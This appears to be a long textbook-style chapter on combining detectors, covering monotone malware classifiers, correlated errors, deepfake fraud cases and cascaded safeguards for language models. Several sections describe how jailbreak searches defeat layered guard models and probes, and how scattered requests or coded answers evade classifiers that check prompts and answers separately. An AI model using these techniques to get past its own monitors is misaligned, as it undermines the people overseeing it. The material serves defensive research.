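Incer and colleagues tested their approach on data from more than 1.1 million Windows programs, training on earlier scans and testing on later ones. An ordinary classifier with all the features detected 74.6% of malware with a false-positive rate of 0.9%. The monotone classifier detected 61.9%, or about one-sixth fewer, with a false-positive rate of 1.0%. They call the difference of about 13 percentage points the cost of security. The loss comes partly from the discarded features and partly from the monotone constraint, but the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes. Neither classifier would suit the mail scanner by itself, because a false-positive rate of 1% would produce more false alarms than its analysts could review.

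They recovered most of the loss by running both classifiers and flagging a program if either did. In one pair, the monotone classifier detected 56% of malware and the ordinary one detected 69%. Together they detected 73%, with a false-positive rate of 1.1%. An attacker limited to the easy changes could evade the ordinary classifier, but the monotone one would still detect its 56%.

Microsoft adopted a similar arrangement in its Defender antivirus service in late 2018. Its monotone models ignore signing certificates and all other evidence that a file is benign. They detect less malware overall than its ordinary models, so Microsoft runs both. Microsoft reported that, on an average of 200,000 devices a month, one of the monotone models blocked malware that nothing else caught. That figure is good evidence that attackers add benign features in practice, although it doesn't show how many false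 alarms the model caused.

### MalSets

Herzog and colleagues designed MalSets, a detector published in November 2026, to provide the same guarantee with a smaller trade-off. It classifies Android apps using the features that DREBIN extracts. Each feature is a short text string, and the median app in their data has 199 features.

Most detectors built on these features keep a fixed list of strings, often 10,000, chosen during training and ignore the rest. Apps change so quickly that 85% of the distinct strings in the later test period never appeared in the training year. Many detectors also add up evidence in a way that is easy to overlook. The first layer of an ordinary neural network stores a set of learned weights for each feature and sums the sets for all the features present, so benign features can cancel malicious ones before the later layers receive any input.

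MalSets changes both parts of this design. It processes an app in four steps:

1. A text-embedding model from OpenAI converts each feature string into a list of 3,072 numbers. It can do this for any string, including one that nobody had used when the detector was trained.
2. A small neural network reduces each list to 200 numbers.
3. Max-pooling combines the features. For each of the 200 positions, MalSets keeps the highest number that any feature in the app produced.
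4. A final layer, called a monotone head, multiplies the 200 maxima by weights that can't be negative and adds them up to give the score.

If *r*₁ to *r*₂₀₀ are the maxima, the score is *c* + *w*₁*r*₁ + … + *w*₂₀₀*r*₂₀₀, where *c* is a constant and every *w* is at least zero. The attacker's additions leave the original features in place, so they can't lower any maximum or the score. The network in the second step can be as complicated as the builder likes, because it processes each feature separately.

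Max-pooling would not be enough without the monotone head, because some of the 200 positions may respond to benign features and the final layer could give them negative weights. An attacker would then raise the values at those positions to lower the score. Herzog and colleagues also built the version without the monotone head, and their strongest attack evaded it 96.5% of the time.

#### Results with and without an attacker

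The data covered 224,965 apps from Google Play, dated from 2021 to 2024, and about 10% were malware. The researchers trained each detector on 2021, tuned it on the first half of 2022 and reported results for the following 30 months. Every month they labelled the 400 new apps the detector was least certain about and used them to update it, which is called active learning. They compared detectors by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, which is high only when both are high.

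All five attackers added up to 100 pieces of code from benign apps to each malicious app. One knew nothing about the detector and chose pieces at random. Another chose at random from pieces that would add a feature the detector could detect. EvadeDroid tried random pieces and kept those that lowered the detector's score, while AdvDroidZero used the detector's responses to guide a more organised search. The strongest attacker had white-box access and always added the piece that lowered the score most. Against the non-monotone detectors, average success ranged from 61.3% for AdvDroidZero to 96.4% for the white-box attack.

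None of the five evaded MalSets. The design guarantees that result, so the experiment mainly confirms that the software implements the mathematics correctly. The researchers also calculated the effect of each addition from stored feature lists instead of building and running every modified app. F1 is more informative than the evasion figure because it also counts the malware MalSets misses, while the evasion figure covers only malware the detector originally caught.

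In another experiment, Herzog and colleagues let the attacks affect retraining. The white-box attacker modified every malicious app from January 2022 onwards, and the modified apps replaced the originals in the pool from which the 400 apps were chosen for labelling. In one version, the attacker stopped modifying an app as soon as the detector classified it as benign. In the other, the attacker continued until the detector's confidence in that classification was also high enough to make the app unlikely to be chosen for labelling.

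| Detector | F1, no attacker | Detected malware that evades the white-box attack's target, no attacked retraining | F1, attacked retraining | F1, attacker also avoids labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalSets | 38.4 | 0% | 38.4 | 38.4 |
| MalSets without the monotone head | 48.1 | 96.5% | 36.7 | 30.3 |
| DRMD, trained by reinforcement learning | 43.6 | 100% | 32.3 | 34.1 |
| TIF, trained to resist drift | 39.6 | 100% | 1.9 | 0.4 |
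| Random forest | 38.3 | 100% | 7.5 | 7.1 |
| DREBIN | 30.5 | 100% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Monotone decision trees, after Incer and colleagues | 23.9 | 0% | 23.9 | 23.9 |

MalSets has the highest F1 in both columns with an attacker. With no attacker, DRMD and TIF beat it, and its lead over the random forest is smaller than the variation between training runs. An F1 of 38.4 is also low. If precision and detection rate were equal, the detector would miss more than 60% of malware and more than 60% of its alarms would be false, even though malware is about 1,000 times as common in this data as in the mail scanner's traffic.

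The most interesting alternative to MalSets is the version without the monotone head. Retraining it on attacked apps cut the share of its detections that the attacker could evade from 96.5% to 24.5%, and brought its F1 within two points of MalSets. An app that barely evades detection has an uncertain score, so it is likely to be among the 400 that get labelled, and the detector then learns from it. When the attacker avoided labelling, the F1 gap widened to about eight points. With no attacker, this version is almost ten points better than MalSets. An organisation that sees few additive attacks and retrains every month might reasonably prefer it, but one that can't count on labelling attacks promptly has a stronger reason to choose MalSets for its guarantee.

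#### Where the lower cost comes from

The monotone head lowers MalSets' F1 by 20% compared with the version without it. Herzog and colleagues also adapted the decision-tree method of Incer and colleagues to the same Android data, where the constraint lowered F1 by 37%. That figure is a fairer comparison for the 20% than the 13-point loss Incer and colleagues originally reported, which was in detection rate on Windows programs. An ordinary neural network had the largest drop. It became safe from additions only when none of its weights could be negative, and its F1 fell from 37.5 to 13.1.

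If a benign app contains every feature that a monotone detector sees in a piece of malware, the detector must score the app at least as high as the malware. It therefore can't flag the malware without also flagging the app. Herzog and colleagues found this problem in 32% of malware when the detector used a fixed list of 10,000 strings, but in only 3% when it used every string.

The text embeddings may matter less than this suggests. A monotone, max-pooled detector with a fixed list of 100,000 strings and no embeddings reached an F1 of 40.5, slightly above MalSets. The embeddings did improve the detector's confidence estimates, making them a better guide to which verdicts were wrong. That is useful when analysts can check only 400 apps a month.

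### Attacks that remove or hide features

The guarantee assumes that every feature of the original app is still visible after the attacker has modified it. Removing features breaks this assumption, and so does obfuscation, which rewrites or encrypts code so that the extractor no longer finds the same strings. Either can lower one of the 200 maxima and therefore the score. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that both are feasible but exclude them from their threat model. They also exclude poisoning, which a monotone head does not prevent. An attacker could add malicious features to benign apps so that the detector learns to treat those features as weaker evidence of malware.

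This is a serious gap for the mail scanner, whose most likely attacker disguises known malware with an off-the-shelf packing tool. Packing can hide the imports and strings that a scanner would otherwise read from the file. The features used by Incer and colleagues partly close this gap, because packing raises the packer feature and some of the imports are collected by running the program in a sandbox, an isolated test machine. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies the monotone constraint to the log of a running program, so extra harmless activity can't lower the score. But malware can check whether it is in a sandbox and do nothing harmful there, which leaves little in the log for the detector to find.

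## Combining several signals

A scanner that reads files and a scanner that runs them have different weaknesses. An attacker who faces both has to defeat both with the same file, which is usually harder than defeating one. How much harder depends on how the system combines the two verdicts and how often both scanners fail on the same files.

### Three combination rules

Suppose the company adds a second detector to its mail scanner, also with a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The most cautious rule blocks an attachment if either detector fires. An attacker then has to evade both, but the company has to deal with false alarms from both. The opposite rule blocks an attachment only if both detectors fire. This removes most false alarms, but an attacker needs to evade only whichever detector is easier to evade.

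A third rule weighs the evidence. The likelihood ratio of an alarm is the share of malicious inputs that set it off divided by the share of benign inputs that do. For the mail scanner it is 90% / 0.1%, or 900. Bayes' theorem then takes a simple form:

odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × likelihood ratio

Before any alarm, the odds that an attachment is malicious are 100 to 999,900, or about 1 to 10,000. One alarm multiplies the odds by about 900, to about 0.09 to 1. That is a probability of about 8%, the same as the scanner's precision. If the new detector also fires, and its errors are independent of the original detector's, the odds rise by another factor of 900, to about 81 to 1, or a probability of about 99%.

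Software usually adds the logarithms of the ratios, which is equivalent to multiplying the ratios. The naive Bayes spam filters that Dalvi et al. and Lowd and Meek attacked work this way, with a log-likelihood ratio as each word's weight. They are called naive because they assume that words occur independently of one another within spam and within legitimate mail.

Unlike the two blocking rules, adding can use scores below the threshold. Suppose an attachment scores just below the threshold on both detectors, and each score is 50 times as common among malicious attachments as among benign ones. Neither detector fires, so both blocking rules pass the attachment. Each score alone implies a probability of about 0.5% that the attachment is malicious. If the scores are independent, together they imply about 20%, well above the 8% implied by a single alarm.

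This method has the drawback that good-word attacks exploit, because the absence of a flag also counts as evidence. Each of these two detectors leaves 10% of malicious attachments and 99.9% of benign ones unflagged, a ratio of about 0.1. If only one detector flags an attachment, the probability that it is malicious is therefore just under 1%, rather than the 8% implied by that flag alone. That is correct for ordinary mail. But an attacker who learns to evade one detector also cancels most of the evidence from the other, whereas the rule that blocks an attachment if either detector flags it would still stop the file.

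### How dependence changes the result

The 99% figure requires the detectors' misses to be independent among malicious attachments and their false alarms to be independent among benign ones. Real detectors rarely meet either condition. Two detectors that read a file's strings will both tend to miss packed files, and two trained on the same labels will tend to make the same mistakes.

Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the two miss rates and ρ the correlation between the misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if both detectors always miss the same files. Then:

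share that both miss = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The product *p*₁*p*₂ is the probability that both detectors miss if their misses are independent. The rest of the formula is the covariance, which equals the correlation ρ times the two standard deviations. A yes-or-no event with probability *p* has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)). If each detector misses 10%, both miss 1% when the misses are independent, but 1% + 0.6 × 9%, or 6.4%, when ρ is 0.6. The company expected the second detector to cut its missed attachments from ten a day to one, but it still misses about six a day.

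The same formula applies to false alarms. Both detectors fire on one benign attachment in a million, or about one a day, if their errors are independent, and on about 600 a day if the correlation is 0.6. The table gives the daily results for each blocking rule, using the same correlation for misses and false alarms.

| Rule | Correlation | Malicious attachments caught | False alarms | Precision |
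|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | – | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Block if either fires | 0 | 99 | 2,000 | 5% |
| Block if either fires | 0.6 | 94 | 1,400 | 6% |
| Block only if both fire | 0 | 81 | 1 | 99% |
| Block only if both fire | 0.6 | 86 | 600 | 13% |

A system that multiplies the two detectors' likelihood ratios gives a 99% probability that an attachment is malicious when only 13% of such attachments are. Even a correlation of 0.1 between the detectors' false alarms would lower the true figure to about 45%, because independent false alarms coincide so rarely that even a minor common cause can produce more joint false alarms than chance does. A single accounting program whose spreadsheets set off both detectors 100 times a day would be enough to lower the figure this much.

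If an alarm from either detector blocks an attachment, adding a second detector with independent errors catches nine more malicious attachments a day but raises 1,000 more false alarms. If the detectors' errors have a correlation of 0.6, the second detector catches about four more and adds 400 false alarms. The ratio of false alarms to catches stays about the same only because the table uses one correlation for both missed malware and false alarms, which may not hold in practice. Two detectors might miss the same malware because both rely on strings, yet raise false alarms on different benign files. The second detector would then add 1,000 false alarms a day while catching only about four more malicious attachments.

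A builder can avoid assuming independence by counting how often both detectors fire on labelled malicious files and on labelled benign ones, and using a single likelihood ratio for the pair. The builder can also fit a logistic regression to the two scores, which divides the weight between detectors that carry the same evidence. Both methods rely on the labelled files, though, and an attacker who tries to evade both detectors at once will send files that both miss.

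### Malware detection from files and from behaviour

Detectors are more likely to fail on different inputs if their failures have different causes. Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026), in *Trident*, tested this idea on Windows malware. Their system takes a majority vote of three components:

- A set of decision trees reads static features of the file, such as its imported functions, strings and byte counts.
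- A set of rules reads a sandbox report, which lists what the program did when it ran: the processes it started, the files it created, the settings it changed.
- A large language model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, reads the same report and gives its own verdict.

The language model also wrote the rules. It identified suspicious behaviours in each of 4,307 malicious programs and turned them into 13,998 rules. The researchers kept the 8,648 that passed several checks, including that a rule must not match any of 7,006 benign programs. They needed these checks because the language model raised too many false alarms by itself. In a sample of 1,000 programs, it detected 96.2% of the malware but flagged 8.8% of the benign programs, which would mean about 88,000 false alarms a day on the mail scanner. It flagged one benign, properly signed program partly because the program changed the computer's proxy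 settings. When the researchers had the model write that suspicion as a rule, the rule matched 2.3% of benign programs, so they could see that it was unreliable and discard it.

The researchers trained the system on programs first seen by September 2019 and tested it on programs from the following year. The trees alone detected 93.6% of malware with a false-positive rate of 0.10%. The rules, with the language model deciding uncertain cases, detected the same share with a false-positive rate of 0.24%. The majority vote detected 96.4% with a false-positive rate of 0.03%. A majority vote can improve both rates because when one component misses malware or raises a false alarm, the other two can outvote it. At Trident's rates, the mail scanner would catch 96 malicious attachments a day and raise about 300 false alarms, for a precision of 24%.

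The components failed on different programs. The malware that the rules missed mostly had very short sandbox reports, because it had crashed or had detected the sandbox and done nothing. Neither problem affects the trees, which do not need the program to run. But in 11 of the 12 test months, the trees missed a larger share of malware from families absent from the training data than the rules did. By the last month they also missed 15% of malware from families they had trained on, compared with 3% for the rules. The trees classified one program from a new family as benign, but it triggered several rules because it behaved like three older families. When the researchers retrained the trees every month with fresh labels, the trees performed nearly as well as Trident, detecting 95.8% of malware with a false-positive rate of 0.08%.

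However, two of the three votes come from the same sandbox report. If malware does nothing in the sandbox, no rule matches, and the language model has little to analyze. The trees may then be outvoted even if they flag the file. The test doesn't show how often an attacker could arrange this, because all the malware in it predates Trident. The programs are also older than the language model, which might have learned about some of them in training. The researchers checked this with 589 malicious programs from 2026 and rules written from other malware of that year. The rules detected 93.9%, about the same as before, but the researchers had no new benign programs to check for false positives.

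Such a system also needs considerable computing power. Saul and colleagues note that a sandbox run can take five minutes or more. At five minutes each, a million attachments a day would keep about 3,500 sandboxes running around the clock, so the mail scanner could use the system only on a small selection of its traffic.

### An early test with attackers who knew the defences

In 2017 researchers were publishing many detectors for adversarial images, which are pictures altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. Most of these detectors were weak individually, but it seemed reasonable that several together might be strong. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested three of them together on small colour photographs, treating an image as an attack if any detector fired. Their attacker had white-box access to the classifier and all three detectors.

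The size of a change to an image is measured here as the square root of the summed squared changes to its pixels, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker needed an average change of 0.11 without any detector and 0.18 with all three, which was still too small for a person to notice. At least one detector fires exactly when the highest of the three scores is above the threshold, so the attacker could treat the three as a single detector and use the usual search to lower that highest score.

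The researchers also built images against one detector at a time and tried them on the others. Images made to fool either of two detectors trained on examples of attacks also fooled the third between 92% and 96% of the time, so the third added almost nothing to the other two. Images made to fool the third detector fooled the other two only 18% and 21% of the time. The order in which a tester tries the detectors can therefore make them look either redundant or complementary.

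He and colleagues also tested a defence whose inventors had designed its parts to complement each other. It compares the classifier's outputs on the original image, a version with fewer colours and a smoothed version, and reports an attack if they differ too much. Reducing the colours removes small changes to many pixels, and smoothing removes large changes to a few. The inventors had reported 99.74% accuracy against static attacks on handwritten digits. The adaptive attack succeeded on every image. On the colour photographs, it beat the whole defence with smaller changes than He and colleagues had needed to beat the colour reduction alone. This suggests that their search against the colour reduction had missed smaller changes that would have worked.

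### Seven safeguards around a language model

Companies also stack safeguards around language models; Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, for instance, screen both prompts and replies. The usual justification is that different safeguards make different mistakes. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) measured whether they do. They surrounded an open model, Vicuna-7B, with seven safeguards against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse:

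- a filter that blocks text the model itself finds improbable
- a simpler statistical check for odd-looking text
- a guard model with 8 billion parameters, which classifies both prompts and replies
- two probes, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activations, one at an early layer and one at a middle layer
- an instruction that reminds the model to refuse harmful requests
- an aggregator that runs several slightly scrambled copies of the prompt and answers according to the majority.

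Alotaibi and Ahmed found that people use "diversity" for three different quantities. Behaviour-level co-vulnerability is the extent to which the same harmful requests get past two safeguards when the attacker writes a separate prompt for each. Prompt-level co-failure, the quantity in the joint-miss formula, is the extent to which two safeguards miss the same prompt. The assembled-stack residual is the share of requests that succeed when the attacker works against all the safeguards together. None of the three can substitute for another. For example, two safeguards might both let the same harmful request through, but each only when it is worded in a way that the other would have caught.

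#### Similar failures without any safeguard

For the behaviour-level measurement, an automated search rewrote 100 harmful requests to defeat each safeguard in turn. Among the 15 pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard model, the correlation in which requests succeeded ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. On their own, these figures suggest that the safeguards share many weaknesses.

But Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the attack three times against the model with no safeguard. The correlation between those runs averaged 0.620. No pair of safeguards had a correlation more than 0.026 above that average, and the three estimates behind the average differed by up to 0.094. Much of the similarity comes from the requests, because some succeed easily against the model and others hardly ever do. Allowing for this removed 71% of the average correlation between the safeguards. A correlation of this kind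 therefore means little until the tester has repeated the attack on the unprotected model, though the result doesn't show that the safeguards are independent.

The prompt-level correlations can mislead in a similar way. When the researchers gave every safeguard the same 800 attack prompts, the improbable-text filter and the early probe had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked any prompts. A designer who looked only at the correlations might conclude that the two work in the same way. The statistical check blocked seven prompts, the middle probe 30 and the guard model 786.

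#### The guard model and the cost of the rest

Without safeguards, the search succeeded on 74% of attempts. The guard model reduced this to 3% and the aggregator to 65%, while none of the other five made a measurable difference. The table compares the main configurations under this attack. Its last column gives the share of 100 harmless requests, written as counterparts to the harmful ones, that went unanswered.

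| Configuration | Attacks that succeed | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 74% | 8% |
| Guard model alone | 3% | 26% |
| The other six together | 57% | 82% |
| All seven | 2% | 83% |

Adding six safeguards to the guard model lowered attack success by less than one percentage point, a difference that could easily be chance, and more than tripled refusals of harmless requests. The combined system also refused 398 of another 400 harmless requests, taken from a collection made to test for over-refusal.

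Testing the safeguards separately would have made the stack look better than it was, on both harmful and harmless requests. When the six weaker safeguards were tested one at a time, 47% of the harmful requests got past every one of them, but 57% got past the six combined. Of the harmless requests, 60% were refused by at least one of the seven safeguards tested alone, but the full stack refused 83%, including 23 requests that no safeguard had refused alone. The joint-miss formula assumes that both detectors judge the same input and that neither one's judgment changes when the other is present. Here the reminder and the aggregator change what the model receives or generates, so the safeguards interact.

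The guard model's result depended on the attack. In a second attack, another language model read the target's replies and used them to rewrite its prompts. This attack tried a median of 24 prompts for each request, compared with 720 for the original search, and was much weaker against most configurations. But it succeeded 19% of the time against the guard model, compared with 3% for the original search. The guard model hardly reduced the second attack's success rate, which was only 22% with no safeguard at all. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that 81% of the attempts against the guard model failed, but most of those would have failed without it. Testing with the original search alone would have made the guard model appear to stop nearly every attack.

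The middle probe shows that a good classifier can be useless against an adaptive attack. It scored a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one 93.3% of the time, and it blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests in their plain form. But it blocked none of 300 prompts that the search had optimised against it. The highest score among them was −10.5, below the threshold of −5.2. The researchers had set that threshold to block 1% of a general collection of instructions, but it blocked 26% of the harmless requests in the test.

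Alotaibi and Ahmed deliberately chose Vicuna-7B, a small 2023 model with weak safety training, because measuring how failures coincide requires enough failures. On their other model, Llama 2 7B, the search succeeded on only about 15 of the 100 requests with no safeguards in place, and it never got past all seven safeguards in 300 attempts. The correlations there were too unstable to interpret. One finding did recur on Llama 2, where 6.3% of requests got past the six weaker safeguards together, although the separate measurements predicted 1.3%. The percentages from these small 2023 models don't transfer to the much larger models that companies now deploy, and the study covers only single-message attacks. The case for attacking the assembled system depends less on the model, and Alotaibi and Ahmed cite other researchers who defeated a safeguard pipeline by breaking its stages in sequence.

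### Evidence from outside the input

All these detectors examine something the attacker wrote or caused the system to produce. A system can also use facts that the attacker doesn't control, such as how long a sender has corresponded with the company. Suppose that 80% of malicious attachments but only 8% of benign ones come from new senders. The likelihood ratio is then 10, and if this signal is independent of the scanner's, a new sender raises the probability that a flagged attachment is malicious from 8% to 47%. Changing the file doesn't affect this signal, so the attacker has to take over the mailbox of an established correspondent or spend time becoming one.

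Account history can help in the same way after a suspicious message has arrived. According to ITPro's *Nearly half of CISOs have been hit by AI deepfake voice calls*, the research firm Gartner advises companies to link such messages with account recovery attempts, newly added devices and financial transactions. An odd phone call followed by a password reset and a large payment is uncommon, even though each of these events is common on its own.

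Provenance is evidence of where a file came from. The C2PA standard attaches a record of origin to an image or video when someone creates it. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) note in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* that re-encoding or screen capture removes this record, so a missing record proves little. A valid record shows where the material originated but not what the sender intends.

#### The Arup and Ferrari frauds

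Such evidence has mattered most in frauds that use deepfakes (synthetic voices or video that imitate real people). In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering and design firm, received a message that appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer in London. The employee had doubts but set them aside after a video call with what looked like the officer and other colleagues. Prakash (2024) reported in *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm* that the employee then made 15 transfers totalling $25.6 million.

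The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to a legislator in June 2024, describes the case without naming the company. The police believed that the fraudsters had made the video in advance from public recordings of the officer, so there was no real conversation. A question that needed a specific answer might have exposed them. The fraudsters ended the meeting on a pretext and sent the payment instructions by instant message. Two sources differ on how the fraud was discovered, but both place the check after the payment. According to Prakash, the employee discovered it by checking with head office, and the whole affair took about a week. Help Net Security's *Deepfake detection is losing ground to generative models* instead reports that it was discovered weeks later, when the company reconciled its accounts.

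In July 2024, a Ferrari executive received WhatsApp messages about a secret acquisition from an unfamiliar number, apparently sent by the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. A phone call followed, in a voice that reproduced Vigna's southern Italian accent. Lepido (2024), in *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question*, reported that the executive noticed a slight mechanical tone and asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier. The caller hung up. A better imitation would not have helped the caller answer, because the recommendation was made in a private conversation.

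Help Net Security notes that automated analysis of the audio or video played no part in either outcome, or in a 2019 fraud in which criminals obtained €220,000 by cloning a chief executive's voice. The cases show that a company can stop a deepfake without a detector that recognises it, but these are only three well-known cases, so they don't show how often a call-back or a personal question fails.

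#### Preventing the fraud rather than detecting the fake

Ho and colleagues at the Vector Institute argue that deepfake research usually measures the wrong outcome. A detector may correctly label a video as synthetic but fail to prevent the fraud, because the victim has already paid or ignores the warning. They propose testing whole interactions instead of clips and recording whether the harmful action took place. A test should also include a group with no defence, since some targets would have refused anyway, and report how many legitimate interactions the defence interrupted. Ho and colleagues also suggest looking for signs in the conversation: a claim of authority that doesn't check out, a request outside the normal process, or a build-up of urgency and secrecy. These signs are plausible, but they have not tested whether people can label them consistently or whether checking for them prevents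 more fraud than analysing the media.

The case for call-backs and second channels is stronger, provided that the second channel is really separate. ITPro's *Deepfake voice calls are taking off, here’s what to do* describes a 2026 case in which the Italian private bank Fideuram reportedly lost $108 million. The victim received a WhatsApp message in the name of the group's chief executive, then a call imitating a lawyer's voice. These seemed to be two people on two channels, but the fraudsters controlled both, so the call added almost no independent evidence and the correlation in the joint-miss formula was close to 1.

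A call-back gives independent evidence only if the employee calls a number the company already had on file, because a number in the suspicious message leads back to the attacker. TechTarget's *Deepfake era demands proof-based security, not just awareness* goes further, recommending that no single interaction be enough to authorise a sensitive action and that the employee be required to get confirmation through two channels the company approved in advance. An attacker would then have to compromise both channels before making the request.

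Checks like these take up people's time, so the base rate matters here too. Ho and colleagues give the example of a defence that stops 90% of attacks and allows 99% of legitimate interactions. If 0.1% of interactions are attacks, its precision is 8.3%. If the company applies it only to a type of request that is an attack 1% of the time, such as urgent changes to a supplier's bank details, precision rises to 47.6%. A precision of 8.3% may still be acceptable before a large transfer, where each false alarm leads to a phone call of a few minutes, but it would not be acceptable for a system that cut off ordinary calls.

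## Running cheap detectors before costly ones

If a detector that needs little computation sent only the most suspicious tenth of the mail scanner's attachments to a sandbox, about 350 sandboxes would be enough instead of 3,500. This arrangement is a cascade, a sequence of detectors in which a less computationally demanding one decides which inputs a more demanding one examines.

The first stage of a cascade sends suspicious inputs to the second stage instead of blocking them, so its false positives use computing time but don't stop anyone's mail. The builder can therefore set a much lower threshold than would be practical for a detector working alone. A scanner that blocked 10% of attachments on its own would stop about 100,000 legitimate files a day, but in a cascade the second stage releases nearly all of them. A miss in the first stage is more serious than a false positive, because the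 second stage never receives the file and can't correct the error.

### Cost and detection rate

Suppose the first stage costs 1 unit per attachment, the second stage costs 3 units, and the first stage escalates 10% of attachments. Then:

average cost = 1 + 10% × 3 = 1.3 units

Running the second stage on every attachment would take 3 units, so the cascade saves more than half. The first stage accounts for 77% of the cascade's 1.3 units because it examines every attachment. Halving the units the first stage uses would lower the total to 0.8, compared with 1.15 for halving the share of attachments it escalates.

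If the first stage escalates 99% of malicious attachments and the second flags 95% of those it receives, the cascade detects 99% × 95%, or about 94%, of them. Of the 100 malicious attachments a day, one gets past the first stage and about five get past the second. Even a perfect second stage could not raise the detection rate above 99%.

The builder has to measure the second stage's error rates on escalated files, because the first stage doesn't choose those files at random. Suppose the second stage would wrongly flag 0.1% of all benign attachments, or 1,000 a day, and the first stage escalates every one of those. A builder who applied the 0.1% rate to the 100,000 files escalated each day would expect only 100 false alarms a day instead of 1,000.

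Like any rule that requires two detectors to agree, a cascade is only as hard to evade as its easier stage, which is often the first. A cascade can also detect fewer attacks than other designs. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a cascade ending in Google's Gemini 4 detected 43% of attacks across three simulated environments, with 3.1 false alarms a day. Another pipeline ending in the same model detected 61%, with 5.8 false alarms a day.

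The first stage can also decide the clearest cases itself. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes a cascade with two thresholds for screening requests to Google's Gemini models. The first stage passes requests that score below the lower threshold, blocks those above the upper one and sends the rest to a language model. This avoids running the language model on obvious attacks, but no later stage corrects a false positive above the upper threshold, so the builder has to set that threshold as strictly as for a detector working alone.

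### Anthropic's first version

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes guard models built to stop people from using jailbreaks to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A language model generated training examples for the classifiers from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. One classifier checked the user's prompt, and another checked the answer as the protected model wrote it and could stop it partway. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and they increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

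The people who tried to break the system attacked an earlier prototype, not the version with those figures. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that works on the great majority of questions in a subject, but it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues tested the later version, which screened only for chemical weapons, with automated attacks. It blocked more than 95% of them, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. Participants in a bug bounty on the first generation did find one universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

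### Judging an answer together with its question

In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared four systems, including their own implementation of the earlier design. Paid testers tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions and each answer scored at least half as high for detail as an unguarded model's.

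| System | Computing cost (separate classifiers = 100) | Traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 |
| Cascade with a linear probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 |

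Classifiers that check prompts and answers separately are vulnerable to attacks that exploit the link between the two. An attacker can scatter a request through harmless-looking text, or get the model to answer in coded language that makes sense only to someone who has seen the prompt. An exchange classifier reads the prompt and then checks the answer against it as the model generates it. This exposes much of the coded language. It also helps with scattered requests, because the model often has to reassemble the pieces before it can answer.

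The exchange classifier roughly halved the rate of vulnerabilities but cost 50% more to run, because a larger model had to read the answers. Such disguises also hurt attackers by making the model's answers less accurate. On a test of graduate-level science questions, one attack reduced the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another reduced it to 49%. Cunningham and colleagues were worried by this gap, because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

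To reduce compute, they put a smaller exchange classifier in front of a larger one. They set the small one's threshold to flag the vast majority of known attacks, and calibrated the larger one to flag 0.1% of a public collection of conversations. The small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and escalated about 10% of traffic, the same proportions as in the 1.3-unit calculation. The system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, but a newer, more efficient second-stage model would have cut compute by a factor of three without a cascade, so the cascade contributed a factor of about 1.8. The rate of vulnerabilities hardly changed.

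### How a linear probe works

Most of the remaining cost was in the first stage, so Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a linear probe, which reuses calculations the protected model has already made. As a language model processes each token (a word or part of a word), every layer of the model produces a list of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

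*z* = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ + *b*

The *a*s are the activations, the *w*s are the weights and *b* is a constant. A higher *z* means stronger evidence of harm. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion.

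Training is harder than it looks from the formula, because each label covers a whole exchange, while the probe has to give a score while the answer is still being written. A harmful exchange and a harmless one may begin with the same words. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout that shared opening, even though nothing in it is harmful.

The researchers averaged *z* over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd token could not trigger an alarm. They then weighted the training error at each position in proportion to *e* raised to that average, so a position scoring 3 points higher gets about 20 times the weight. In a harmful exchange, the probe therefore learns mainly from the passages it scores highest and is penalized little for scoring the opening as harmless. In a harmless exchange, a single confident false alarm dominates the error. This suits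 a system in which one flag is enough to stop an answer.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, all by testers whose exchanges had not been used in training. The probe missed fewer attacks than the small external classifier and almost matched the large one. Averaging the probe's score with the large classifier's worked better than using either alone, and better than combining the two external classifiers.

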